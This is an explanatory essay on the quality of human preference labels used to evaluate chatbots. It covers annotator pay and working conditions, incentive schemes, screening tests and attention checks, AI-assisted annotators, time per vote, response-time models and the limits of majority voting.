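Much of the human feedback behind commercial chatbots comes from contractors rather than volunteers or participants in academic studies. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents 15 interviews and a survey of 160 US data workers, which the union carried out with the organization TechEquity. The survey respondents do many kinds of work on AI systems, including rating search results. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year.

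Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received pay when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour for all 37 hours. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

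Some of the complaints are directly relevant to label quality. In the survey, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. More than half of those given an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Without enough training or time, even a conscientious annotator may have to guess whether an answer about chemistry is right.

Workers with grievances may have been more willing to answer a union's survey. The survey also recorded how workers felt about their training and time limits, but didn't measure their accuracy. Even so, researchers who use commercially collected preference labels should not assume that the annotators worked under the same conditions as MT-Bench's graduate students.

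### What each form of payment rewards

The form of payment matters as well as the amount. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three forms on Mechanical Turk, using a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. Workers examined graphs of a star's brightness and marked any dip that a passing planet might have caused. Some were paid per graph, some for their time, and some for each dip they marked.

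Each pay scheme had an obvious loophole, which the researchers closed with a rule. They set a minimum of five seconds per graph so that workers paid by the graph could not click straight through. They ended the task after three minutes of inactivity so that workers paid by time could not sit idle. They allowed at most eight marks per graph so that workers paid by the mark could not cover a graph with false ones.

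Paying per comparison, like paying per graph, tempts annotators to rush. An annotator who chooses at random earns as much per vote as one who checks every fact, and earns it sooner. Piece rates can work well where poor work is easy to spot. Mao and colleagues cite a study of the car-glass company Safelite, which became 44% more productive when it began paying installers per windshield instead of by the hour, under a policy that discouraged shoddy work. A careless vote between two travel posts is much harder to identify than a badly fitted windshield.

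Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but gives annotators little reason to work steadily. A bonus for accuracy rewards care directly, provided that the researcher can tell which votes are accurate. Unpaid voters gain nothing by voting quickly or often, and many come to a site like Arena with a real question, but they face no penalty for clicking without reading.

### Experiments on pay and quality

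Mao and colleagues spent about the same amount per worker under all three payment schemes, but accuracy and time spent differed significantly between them. With a suitable scheme, paid workers were about as accurate as the volunteers and possibly faster. A researcher with a fixed budget can therefore affect quality by changing the payment scheme.

Raising pay has had less consistent effects. Mao and colleagues recount that Mason and Watts found in 2009 that Mechanical Turk workers completed more tasks when each task paid more, but did not do them better. Mason and Watts attributed this to anchoring, since workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the higher pay did not motivate them further. Paying workers only after they finished a bundle of tasks produced better work for less money than paying for each task.

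Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that money improved quality. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone could earn a base payment of 50 cents. The researchers randomly assigned workers to receive no bonus, an extra $1 whatever they did, or an extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. They also told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment.

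Among workers without that guarantee, those offered the accuracy bonus and those given the extra $1 unconditionally both found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those with no bonus. Tripling the pay therefore added only 6.5 percentage points to the share of planted mistakes that workers found. Both effects were only just statistically significant. The accuracy bonus was cheaper, because the researchers did not have to pay it to everyone.

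The guarantee lowered workers' performance by a similar amount. With no bonus, workers who knew that finding one mistake was enough to get paid found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without the guarantee. On Mechanical Turk, a researcher can reject a submission, in which case the worker loses the payment and their approval rating falls. Ho and colleagues conclude that workers treat even a flat payment as partly dependent on quality. Higher pay gives them more to lose from a rejection, which could explain why an unconditional bonus helped.

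This may also explain why their result differs from that of Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments used tasks so easy that people did well for little money, or gave instructions that made the required standard clear. The size of the bonus also matters. An earlier experiment that offered a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents found little difference between incentive schemes, perhaps because the bonus was not worth the extra work.

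Ho and colleagues tried accuracy bonuses on four tasks and found that they helped only where people who spent longer also did better. In a chatbot comparison, more effort helps an annotator find a calculation error or a made-up reference, but it may not help them choose between two equally good blog posts. Higher pay should therefore improve votes on math and coding questions more than votes that depend on taste. This is an inference from other tasks, since these experiments came before modern chatbots.

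Threatening to reject annotators' work is also less suited to comparisons than to proofreading, because a preference can't be checked independently the way a spelling correction can. An annotator who fears rejection may choose the answer they think the researcher would prefer.

### Checking care when there is no right answer

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem for people who compare language model answers. In their mathematical model, an annotator either judges a comparison carefully or flips a coin. The company wants to know the share of comparisons that the annotator judges carefully, called "care" below. The usual method is to have an expert judge some of the same comparisons and see how often the two agree:

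agreement with expert = 1/2 + (care × clarity) / 2

Clarity measures how strongly careful annotators and the expert lean toward the same answer. It is 1 if both always choose the same answer and 0 if either is evenly split. For one comparison, clarity is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert would choose the first answer.

Suppose that on every comparison, careful annotators and the expert each have a 70% chance of choosing the more popular answer. Clarity is then 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A careful annotator would agree with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flipped a coin on a fifth of the comparisons would agree 56.4% of the time. To catch 80% of these less careful annotators while wrongly accusing 5% of careful ones, the company would need the expert to check almost 6,000 votes from each annotator.

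Liu and colleagues get lower numbers for real preference data because some comparisons are clearer than these. They also assume an ideal inspector who knows exactly how likely people are to prefer each answer. Even then, three of their four datasets need about 100 to 500 checked votes per annotator to reduce errors to a reasonable level. They point out that if an annotator produces 1,000 votes a week and the company checks them weekly, it might as well pay the experts who do the checking to annotate instead.

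Their alternative is a repeat test, which has a similar formula:

agreement with self = 1/2 + (care × stability) / 2

Stability measures how consistent the annotator is when paying attention. If it is 0.8, a careful person repeats 90% of their choices and someone who guesses on a fifth of comparisons repeats 82%. With the same error rates as before, the company could tell the two apart with about 100 repeated comparisons. The annotator does not need to share the expert's taste for this method to work.

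The advantage depends on careful people being consistent, and they may be less consistent than Liu and colleagues assume. In the memory study described earlier, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If careful people could do no better than that when choosing between two options, the company would need more than 1,000 repeated comparisons to make the same distinction. That estimate is pessimistic because the participants could also call a tie and some of their votes may have been careless.

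Annotators can also easily be self-consistent without reading the answers. They will pass if they always pick the longer answer or remember their earlier choice. They will also pass if they always click the left-hand answer, unless the researchers swap the order the second time.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to link pay to these checks. The company could offer a single bonus for passing a threshold, or it could raise pay in proportion to the measured consistency. Both leave the company somewhat worse off than if it could directly observe how carefully annotators work. With four times as many checks, that loss falls to about a quarter under proportional pay but only to about half under the single bonus. Proportional pay is therefore better when the company can run many checks, assuming annotators respond to money as the model predicts.

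In a comparison study, a bonus for agreeing with other annotators would reward people for predicting the popular choice. Someone who preferred the short answer but expected most people to choose the long one would earn more by voting for the long one. Agreement would rise, but the votes would contain less information about what people like. Such a bonus makes sense in proofreading, where everyone is looking for the same mistakes.

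### AlpacaFarm's qualification test

Many studies screen annotators before the main work. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 Mechanical Turk workers a test of 25 comparisons and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. Five student authors created the test by judging a shared set of comparisons and selecting ones on which most of them agreed. The chatbot answers in the test came from an older, fairly weak language model, so some of the differences were probably easier to see than those between good chatbots.

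A test like this excludes nearly all people who click at random. To pass, they must match the researchers' answers on at least 18 of 25 two-option questions. The table shows how likely people are to pass, depending on how often they would agree with the researchers over many such questions.

| Long-run agreement with the researchers | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 2% |
| 60% | 15% |
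| 70% | 51% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | more than 99% |

But the test doesn't show why someone disagrees with the researchers. One annotator may read every answer carefully but want different things from a chatbot than the researchers do, and so agree with them 60% of the time. Another may share the researchers' taste, agreeing with them 75% of the time when paying attention, but guess carelessly on three fifths of the questions. Both would have the same expected score and the same 15% chance of passing.

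This selection is partly circular. Dubois and colleagues told annotators to follow their own judgment and preferences, including their own sense of style, but admitted only people whose preferences resembled those of five students at one university. The selected annotators will agree with one another more than the general public would. Any preference the researchers share, such as a liking for long or neatly organized answers, may also influence the win rates.

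The annotators in AlpacaFarm favored longer answers, choosing them 62% of the time, and chose answers containing lists 69% of the time. These preferences may be common among people generally, or the screening test may have strengthened them. The votes of the 18 rejected workers on a neutral set of comparisons would help settle the question.

The researchers also compared each annotator's votes with GPT-4's during the main work. One person agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which is no better than chance, so the researchers stopped working with that person and removed their votes. Carelessness is a plausible explanation for the low agreement. However, the study also used human votes to test simulated annotators, some of them based on GPT-4, and removing a person for disagreeing with GPT-4 makes that test slightly easier for GPT-4. Inconsistent votes on a repeated comparison, or an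 objectively wrong answer to a test question, would have been a more independent reason to exclude someone.

Shorter screening tests are less reliable. The Prolific workers who judged the Chatbot Arena sample had to score above 80% on ten questions, so they had to match the answer key on at least nine. Someone who would agree with the key on 90% of such questions would fail about a quarter of the time.

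Researchers can reduce the circularity by testing only clear cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used four test questions on which people in a pilot had agreed strongly. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a wrong response is more likely to show carelessness than unusual taste. But someone can pass with just enough attention to spot the obvious cases, and then skim the difficult ones.

### Attention checks and the cost of screening

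An attention check looks like an ordinary question but contains an instruction to give a particular response. The correct response does not depend on taste, so the check avoids the circularity of a qualification test. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, the check was a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers, and 62 of the 200 workers failed it.

All 200 workers had completed more than 1,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk with an approval rate of at least 99%. A high approval rate therefore gives little assurance of careful work, perhaps because few researchers reject poor submissions. The entry test paid the equivalent of $2 an hour, so some workers may also have decided it was not worth reading properly.

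Excluding the workers who failed raised average Krippendorff's alpha on the test from 0.25 to 0.41. The researchers then compared the remaining workers' ratings with their own, and only 26 workers made no more than one mistake. They invited those workers to rate another ten sets of summaries, and 12 finished. Finding each of the 12 cost $43. AlpacaFarm's test was cheaper, at $6.50 per candidate, or about $14 for each person kept, before platform fees.

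The 12 workers agreed with one another more than three researchers did on the same ratings. The highest Cohen's kappa between two workers was 0.55, while the researchers reached only 0.27. But on another set of judgments, the workers agreed with experts less than was hoped by Zhang, Mille and colleagues, who concluded that the workers needed more training on correctness.

Discarding people after they have done the work raises the cost of usable data. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the researchers disregarded 23 of 41 crowd workers because of inattention and poor work. They still had to pay everyone, which raised the cost from a nominal $40.98 per 100 examples to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Local students cost $68.75 per 100. The students were also more accurate than crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), although the student sample was too small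 to rule out chance. A higher hourly wage can therefore cost less overall if it attracts people whose votes are usable.

### Screening volunteers

Researchers have less control over unpaid voters on a public website. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who occasionally see two answers to their own question and click the better one. These users often know more about the question than a hired annotator would, but they have no incentive or duty to choose carefully. The company cannot easily give them test questions or make them judge the same comparison twice.

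Cai and Li suggest always taking the two answers from different models, one of which is known to be stronger. Attentive users might choose the stronger model 60% of the time, while a user who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time. Over many votes, researchers can use this difference to tell who is paying attention without reading the conversations. With a 10-point gap and the same error rates as in the earlier examples, telling a fully attentive user from a random one takes about 150 votes per user, and few casual visitors vote that often.

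The method also has some of the same circularity as AlpacaFarm's test. In their main analysis, Cai and Li assume that all attentive users prefer the stronger model at the same rate. A user who consistently likes the weaker model's shorter answers, or who asks about topics the weaker model handles well, will therefore look inattentive. Cai and Li propose grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. This would help with differences between topics but would not fully separate unusual taste from carelessness.

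### Annotators who use AI

Some annotators now use a language model to do the work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written responses from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or become better at recognizing AI writing. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, whose instructions did not forbid it.

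Those figures are for researchers who noticed AI use. For workers, Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% relied on language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used them for open-ended questions. Workers may underreport AI use because they could lose their pay for it. But those who use AI may not use it for every answer, so the share of responses written with AI may be lower than the share of workers who use it.

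The figures also don't apply directly to comparisons. A chatbot saves a worker the effort of writing a paragraph, but the easiest way to avoid reading two answers is to click at random. Random clickers will probably fail a qualification test or an attention check, while workers who paste both answers into a chatbot may pass, so stricter screening could replace some random votes with votes chosen by a chatbot.

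Votes that annotators get from a chatbot would be difficult to detect. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-generated responses, 64% had relied on writing style, which a vote doesn't have. The same share had noticed unusually fast work, but copying answers into a chatbot and waiting for a verdict takes time. Among researchers who took precautions, 61% used attention checks, which language models can pass. About a third disabled copying and pasting, which makes using AI less convenient, but annotators can still send a chatbot a screenshot.

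When a study uses human votes to test an LLM judge, votes secretly cast by language models can inflate the judge's measured agreement with people more than they inflate agreement between annotators. Suppose two people agree on 65% of comparisons, and the judge agrees with people equally often. If a third of the votes come from language models that agree with the judge, and with one another, 95% of the time, the judge's measured agreement with "human" votes rises to 75%. Agreement between annotators rises only to about 68%, because both votes come from a language model in only one pair out of nine. The judge then seems to represent people better than they represent one another, although its real agreement with people is still 65%.

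Random votes have the opposite effect, since they lower the judge's measured agreement. In a study that contains both, the two effects could cancel out and leave the reported figure correct. Researchers can learn more by having some annotators vote under supervision, without access to other software, and checking their votes against those of remote workers on the same comparisons.

Velutharambath and colleagues' survey distinguishes studies of authentic human judgment from factual tasks, where AI assistance may do little harm. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which collected preference data for training, annotators who checked facts with language models and other tools performed better than people working without them, particularly on objective questions. Such labels may be excellent for training a model to solve math problems, but they are a poor test of whether an LLM judge agrees with people,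 because a language model has already influenced the human choices.

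## How long a comparison takes and what haste does

In the two 2023 studies whose pay is best documented, annotators averaged less than a minute per vote. That is enough time to read two short answers, but not to read two long ones and check their facts. Researchers can't fix this by discarding the fastest votes, because people also vote quickly when one answer is clearly better.

### Working out time from pay

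Many studies do not report how long annotators took. Where annotators earn a fixed amount per item and the researchers also give an hourly rate, the time follows from the pay:

seconds per item = 3,600 × pay per item / pay per hour

Zheng and colleagues paid MT-Bench annotators $1 a question, which came to roughly $35 an hour. At that rate, annotators spent about 103 seconds on each question, or about 51 seconds on each of its two votes.

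Dubois and colleagues reported a rate of $21 an hour for AlpacaFarm. Workers were paid $0.25 per vote, which implies that each comparison took about 43 seconds. Using the full $0.30 cost of a vote instead gives an estimate of 51 seconds.

The documentation for AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark built on AlpacaFarm's prompts and human votes, gives an estimated median time for human annotation of 36,800 seconds per 1,000 examples, or about 37 seconds each. At 25 cents a vote, an annotator who always took 37 seconds would earn about $24 an hour instead of $21. A few very slow votes could explain the gap, since they reduce hourly earnings but barely change the median time.

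The MT-Bench estimate is rougher. If "around $35" means anything from $32.50 to $37.50, a vote took between 48 and 55 seconds. Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they timed the work, and any breaks would mean less time spent reading. Annotators also spent some of the time reading GPT-4's reasoning when it disagreed with them. An average vote in these studies probably took between 35 and 55 seconds.

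### Time to read the answers

Whether 50 seconds is hasty depends on the length of the answers. AlpacaFarm's starting model wrote answers averaging 278 characters, or a little under 50 words. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, an annotator could read two of them in about 23 seconds, leaving about 27 seconds to read the prompt and decide.

Answers grew longer as the researchers improved the model. When they generated 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, the average length rose to 570 characters. Two answers of that length take about 48 seconds to read, slightly longer than the average AlpacaFarm vote took.

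MT-Bench answers could be longer still. Zheng and colleagues reproduce two answers, from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. Together they contain more than 400 words, which take at least 100 seconds to read, about twice the average time per vote. Other MT-Bench answers are a line or two long, so annotators may have spent more time on the long ones. Annotators also did not need to reread the opening answers before voting on the follow-ups.

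At about 250 words a minute, two 500-word answers take about four minutes to read, not counting any fact-checking. In 51 seconds, an annotator could read about 100 words of each. That may be enough to see that one chatbot has misunderstood the question, but not to find a false claim in the last paragraph or notice that an answer improved after a bad start.

### Lawyers comparing legal work

Professional work shows the same pattern, though judging takes longer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against an opponent's brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in precision, completeness and four other respects.

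Each lawyer alternated between comparing the three answers in pairs on one task and scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria worth set numbers of points, on the next. The lawyers produced 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores in about 242 hours. That total excludes 56 records longer than 30 minutes, the longest of which lasted over two days and presumably included time away from the screen.

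The researchers valued the time of lawyers at partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125 an hour, for a total of $48,500. The total is an estimate of what the time was worth, not what the study paid, because the firms' lawyers volunteered.

| | Comparing two answers | Scoring against a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
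| Share of pairs in which the better-designed answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgments | 0.91 | 0.15 |

Comparisons took about 40% as long as rubric scoring and came much closer to the intended order. The rubrics did worse partly because, in about three quarters of single-criterion checks, answers from two different quality levels received the same number of points. Rubrics still record why an answer gained or lost points, which a preference alone does not.

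The lawyers made their comparisons quickly for the amount of text involved. The median comparison took less than two minutes, although they were allowed up to 20. In about half of the comparisons, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, so the longer answer alone would take at least about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Each answer appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons on a task, so the lawyers had already read some of the text.

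Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time with shortcuts, such as favoring the longer answer. In 99.3% of comparisons, the longer answer was also the one designed to be better. The lawyers matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, so they did not simply choose by length.

To test the effect of length, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent answer had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance. The plausible range for that share is wide, from 44% to 94%.

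Hurried readers can be expected to prefer longer answers, because length is visible at a glance. This preference does not prove haste, however, since a longer legal analysis may cover more of the problems a client could face, and the rewritten answers may have gained useful content as they grew longer.

### Whether slower votes are better

Yang and colleagues also split the judgments by how long they took. Lawyers chose the better-designed answer in 70.8% of comparisons that took at least the median time and in 64.9% of faster ones. For rubric scores, the difference was less than one percentage point.

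This is modest evidence that taking longer helps. The researchers did not randomly assign lawyers to work quickly or slowly, so the slower judgments may have come from more careful people or from different tasks. Matching the intended order is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience matched it 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been worse at the task, or they may have disliked the long answers that the researchers treated as excellent.

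Votes took much longer in *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026). Mechanical Turk workers chose between two answers to a question about long videos and explained each choice in at least 20 words. The study took 87 hours and produced 456 usable votes, or about 11 minutes per usable vote. All three annotators agreed on 126 of the 152 pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78, well above the values for most comparisons of general chatbot answers.

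The extra time is only one possible reason. The researchers had inserted visual errors into the answers, so each pair had an intended winner that annotators could identify from the video. The website also highlighted the differences between the answers and pointed to the relevant moments in the video. Annotators could therefore spend their time checking facts instead of deciding which answer they liked.

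Older research on machine-written text suggests what inexpert or hurried readers miss. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites Clark and colleagues (2021), who found that Mechanical Turk workers were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content. It also cites Karpinska and colleagues (2021) as evidence that telling human writing from machine writing had come to require experts such as English teachers. Teachers differ from crowd workers in skill as well as pace, so their better performance does not show that crowd workers would do as well if they slowed down.

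AlpacaEval's documentation similarly states that crowd workers often favor style over factual accuracy. In its data, always picking the longer answer matched the most common human choice 62.2% of the time, while individual annotators matched the most common choice of the others 65.7% of the time. An annotator who picked the longer answer without reading either one would therefore look almost as reliable as one who read both.

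Fatigue could have a similar effect to haste, but there is little direct evidence about it in chatbot comparisons. Dubois and colleagues planned for about 20,000 comparisons over two weeks, in batches of 15. If the 16 workers who qualified shared these equally, each would make about 1,250 comparisons, which would take about 15 hours at 43 seconds a vote. That total is manageable, but someone who did most of it in a few long sittings might read less carefully toward the end.

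For *PRD* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers compared chatbot answers on a form with space for explanations. One task could take six to ten minutes, so the researchers added a button for saving unfinished work, which lets people rest without losing their pay. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to randomize the order of comparisons and check whether workers become less consistent on repeated comparisons as a session goes on. JudgmentBench randomized the order of its tasks, which at least prevents tiredness from always affecting the same ones.

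### What a fast vote can mean

Psychologists have found that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of shoppers, who quickly skip a product they strongly dislike and hesitate over one they might want. A vote shows only which answer won, but a website can also record response time for free, so several researchers have proposed using it to estimate how strongly a person prefers the chosen answer.

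*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) draws on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. In this model, a person gathers noisy impressions of which option is better, keeps a running total, and chooses as soon as the total reaches a fixed threshold for either option. A strong preference moves the total steadily toward one threshold, so the choice is faster and more predictable than when the preference is weak and the total wanders.

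With the noise set to a standard size, the model gives two formulas:

chance of choosing the favored answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

Here v is the strength of the preference and a is the threshold, the amount of evidence a person wants before choosing. The time covers the decision but not the reading. In the table below, a careful annotator takes 60 seconds on average to decide between two equally good answers. The hasty annotator has the same preferences but chooses after half as much evidence.

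| Careful: chooses favored answer | Careful: average time | Hasty: chooses favored answer | Hasty: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no preference) | 60 s | 50% | 15 s |
| 70% | 57 s | 60% | 15 s |
| 90% | 44 s | 75% | 14 s |
| 99% | 26 s | 91% | 11 s |

A quick vote can come from a careful annotator with a strong preference, whose fastest votes are the most dependable, or from a hasty annotator, who decides on little evidence, votes quickly on everything and makes more mistakes. The time alone is not enough to tell which. In real data, the effects of easy comparisons and haste may also partly cancel out. Easy comparisons should have raised the accuracy of the faster votes in JudgmentBench while haste lowered it, so the six-point gap could understate the harm from haste.

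In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) try to infer preference strength from response times, which also depend on the annotator's usual pace and the complexity of the task. Their method groups similar comparisons, such as all those judged by one person, so that an annotator who is always quick is compared only with themselves. It ranks the votes in each group from fastest to slowest and trains a model to treat the faster choices as stronger preferences.

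In tests on artificial data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as standard training to match its performance. The response times were simulated, so the tests do not show how well the method would work with real ones. In their language-model experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators, not response times, to estimate preference strength.

Reading time makes the problem harder for chatbot answers than for products. At 240 words a minute, two 50-word answers take 25 seconds to read and two 500-word answers take 250. This 225-second difference is several times larger than any difference in decision time in the table above, so unless researchers adjust for length, they will mostly be measuring how much text there was to read.

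### Why a simple time cut-off removes good votes

A common response to haste is to delete every vote cast faster than some limit. An invented example shows how this can backfire. Suppose a study has 1,000 votes on two chatbots:

- 300 are careful votes on easy comparisons, where the stronger chatbot wins 95% of the time. Annotators cast 120 of these in under 15 seconds.
- 600 are careful votes on close comparisons, where each chatbot wins half the time. Annotators cast 12 of these in under 15 seconds.
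- 100 are random clicks, 80 of them in under 15 seconds.

A 15-second limit removes most of the random clicks, but 132 of the 212 votes it removes (62%) are careful ones. This makes the result less accurate. The stronger chatbot's win rate is 65% among all the careful votes and 63.5% with the random clicks included. Applying the limit lowers it to 60.3%, because this deletes many of the easy comparisons that the stronger chatbot won.

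Whether a time cut-off helps depends on the share of random votes, and it would probably help if half of all votes were random. But a cut-off can also favour one chatbot, which is easy to overlook because it seems to affect only the quality of the votes. Deleting easy comparisons can also lower the agreement rate, making the remaining annotators look less reliable than they are.

A minimum time based on the length of the answers makes more sense than one minimum for every comparison. Ten seconds may be plenty if one chatbot returned an error message, but it is suspicious for two 500-word essays that both begin well. It is safer still for researchers to give unusually fast annotators clear-cut test questions or repeat comparisons, and remove only those who fail.

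Very slow votes are not necessarily careful, as the two-day record in JudgmentBench shows. Yang and colleagues excluded records of more than 30 minutes from their time calculation but kept the judgments. An annotator can also get around a published time limit by opening a comparison, doing something else for a minute and then clicking at random.

### Effort needed to tell two chatbots apart

The total time annotators spend voting is the time per vote multiplied by the number of votes a study needs, which depends partly on the question they answer. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared five evaluation designs in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, using crowd workers and a family of chatbots that predate ChatGPT. They paired the main chatbot, BlenderBot, with three alternatives: a version that could give shorter replies, a much smaller version, and a version trained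 on Reddit posts but not on conversations.

In two of the designs, workers read whole conversations, either between a chatbot and a person or between a chatbot and itself, and then chose between chatbots. In another, workers chatted and picked one of two replies at every turn. In the remaining two, workers talked to a single chatbot and rated either each reply or the whole conversation. The table shows how often the main chatbot won when workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to. For the single-chatbot designs, the researchers estimated win rates by sampling ratings of each chatbot and comparing them.

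| Design | Against shorter replies | Against smaller version | Against version without conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a reply at each turn (first turn excluded) | 67% | 52% | 82% |
| Compare conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare chatbots' conversations with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Rate each reply of one chatbot | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate one whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

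No design was best for all three pairs of chatbots. Reading conversations side by side made differences in length easy to see. Picking replies during a live chat worked best when one chatbot had no conversation training, perhaps because a nonsensical reply is most obvious to the person who just asked the question. Rating a whole conversation was slightly better at distinguishing the large version from the small one, though every design found only a small difference between them.

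A study needs far fewer votes when the true win rate is higher. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 780 independent votes if the true win rate is 55%, 190 if it is 60%, and 47 if it is 70%. In Smith and colleagues' study, 324 whole-conversation comparisons took an average of 6.03 hours of workers' time, or 67 seconds each. At that speed, comparing conversations that chatbots had with themselves would take about 15 hours to separate the large and small versions, but only about 20 minutes to detect the difference in reply length. These estimates exclude the time needed to train workers.

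However, a higher win rate does not always mean less work. When Smith and colleagues counted each live chat as a single win for whichever chatbot won more turns, the win rate rose from the 82% in the table to 93%. But this reduced each chat's several votes to one, and they found that they needed more conversations to get a significant result.

They also divided the ratings into 45-minute blocks of work and measured how much the win rate varied between blocks. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for comparisons of chatbots' conversations with themselves, and 14 to 16 points for ratings of one whole conversation. Ratings of single chatbots also changed from day to day, probably because different workers were available, so the researchers had to test all the chatbots at the same time.

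Single-chatbot ratings have the practical advantage that workers answered three questions at once, on preference, humanness and interest. This took 4.39 hours per chatbot, or about 9 hours for two. Picking replies took 5.73 hours per question, or about 17 hours for all three. These totals reflect how many ratings the researchers chose to collect, not how many each design needed.

Longer answers make every design take more time. Suppose two current chatbots write 500-word answers and have a true win rate of 55% to 45%. Collecting 780 votes to tell them apart takes 11 hours at MT-Bench's pace of 51 seconds per vote. It would take 54 hours if annotators read both answers in full, so researchers who budget for 11 hours are relying on them to skim.

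## What majority voting adds and what it hides

Many studies collect three or five votes on each comparison and combine them into a majority label. Majority voting corrects occasional mistakes if annotators make them independently, but it doesn't correct a bias that most annotators share. Some comparisons would divide careful people no matter how many were asked. Majority voting produces a winner for these too, and the label makes that winner look as certain as any other.

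### The gain from independent votes

Suppose that one of two answers is better, and that each annotator has the same probability p of choosing it, whatever the others do. A majority of three is right if all three annotators are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives:

accuracy of three votes = 3p² − 2p³

If each annotator is right 70% of the time, three votes are right 78.4% of the time and five votes 83.7%.

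| One vote | Three votes | Five votes | 21 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | more than 99.9% |

Going from one vote to three triples the cost but adds at most 9.6 percentage points of accuracy. The gain is largest when annotators are right about 79% of the time. It is smaller for better annotators because they make fewer mistakes to correct, and for annotators close to 50% because their votes provide little information.

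The table illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If voters choose independently between two options and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, as in the first row, the majority's accuracy falls as the group grows. The theorem also assumes that one option is correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. This usually holds when annotators compare answers to a math problem but may not when they compare travel posts.

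Majority labels can work well when annotators apply a common definition. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers decided whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. An expert who judged 120 of the comments without seeing the workers' labels matched the majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another (average kappa of 0.65 against 0.47), which suggests that the workers' mistakes were partly independent. But these workers answered two specific questions about each comment, whereas people comparing chatbot answers usually decide for themselves what makes one better.

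### Errors that annotators share

Independence is the condition most likely to fail. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe it as "notoriously violated" and prove a weaker theorem that does not assume it, in which large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups.

Majority voting helps less when annotators share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Suppose that on 80% of comparisons, each annotator has an 80% chance of picking the better answer. On the other 20%, the worse answer is longer and looks more thorough, so the chance falls to 30%. Average accuracy for a single annotator is then 70%. Three votes raise it to 76.0% and five to 78.6%, compared with 78.4% and 83.7% if annotators were 70% accurate on every comparison. With hundreds of votes per comparison, accuracy levels off at about 80%, because the majority still picks the worse answer on nearly all the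 misleading comparisons.

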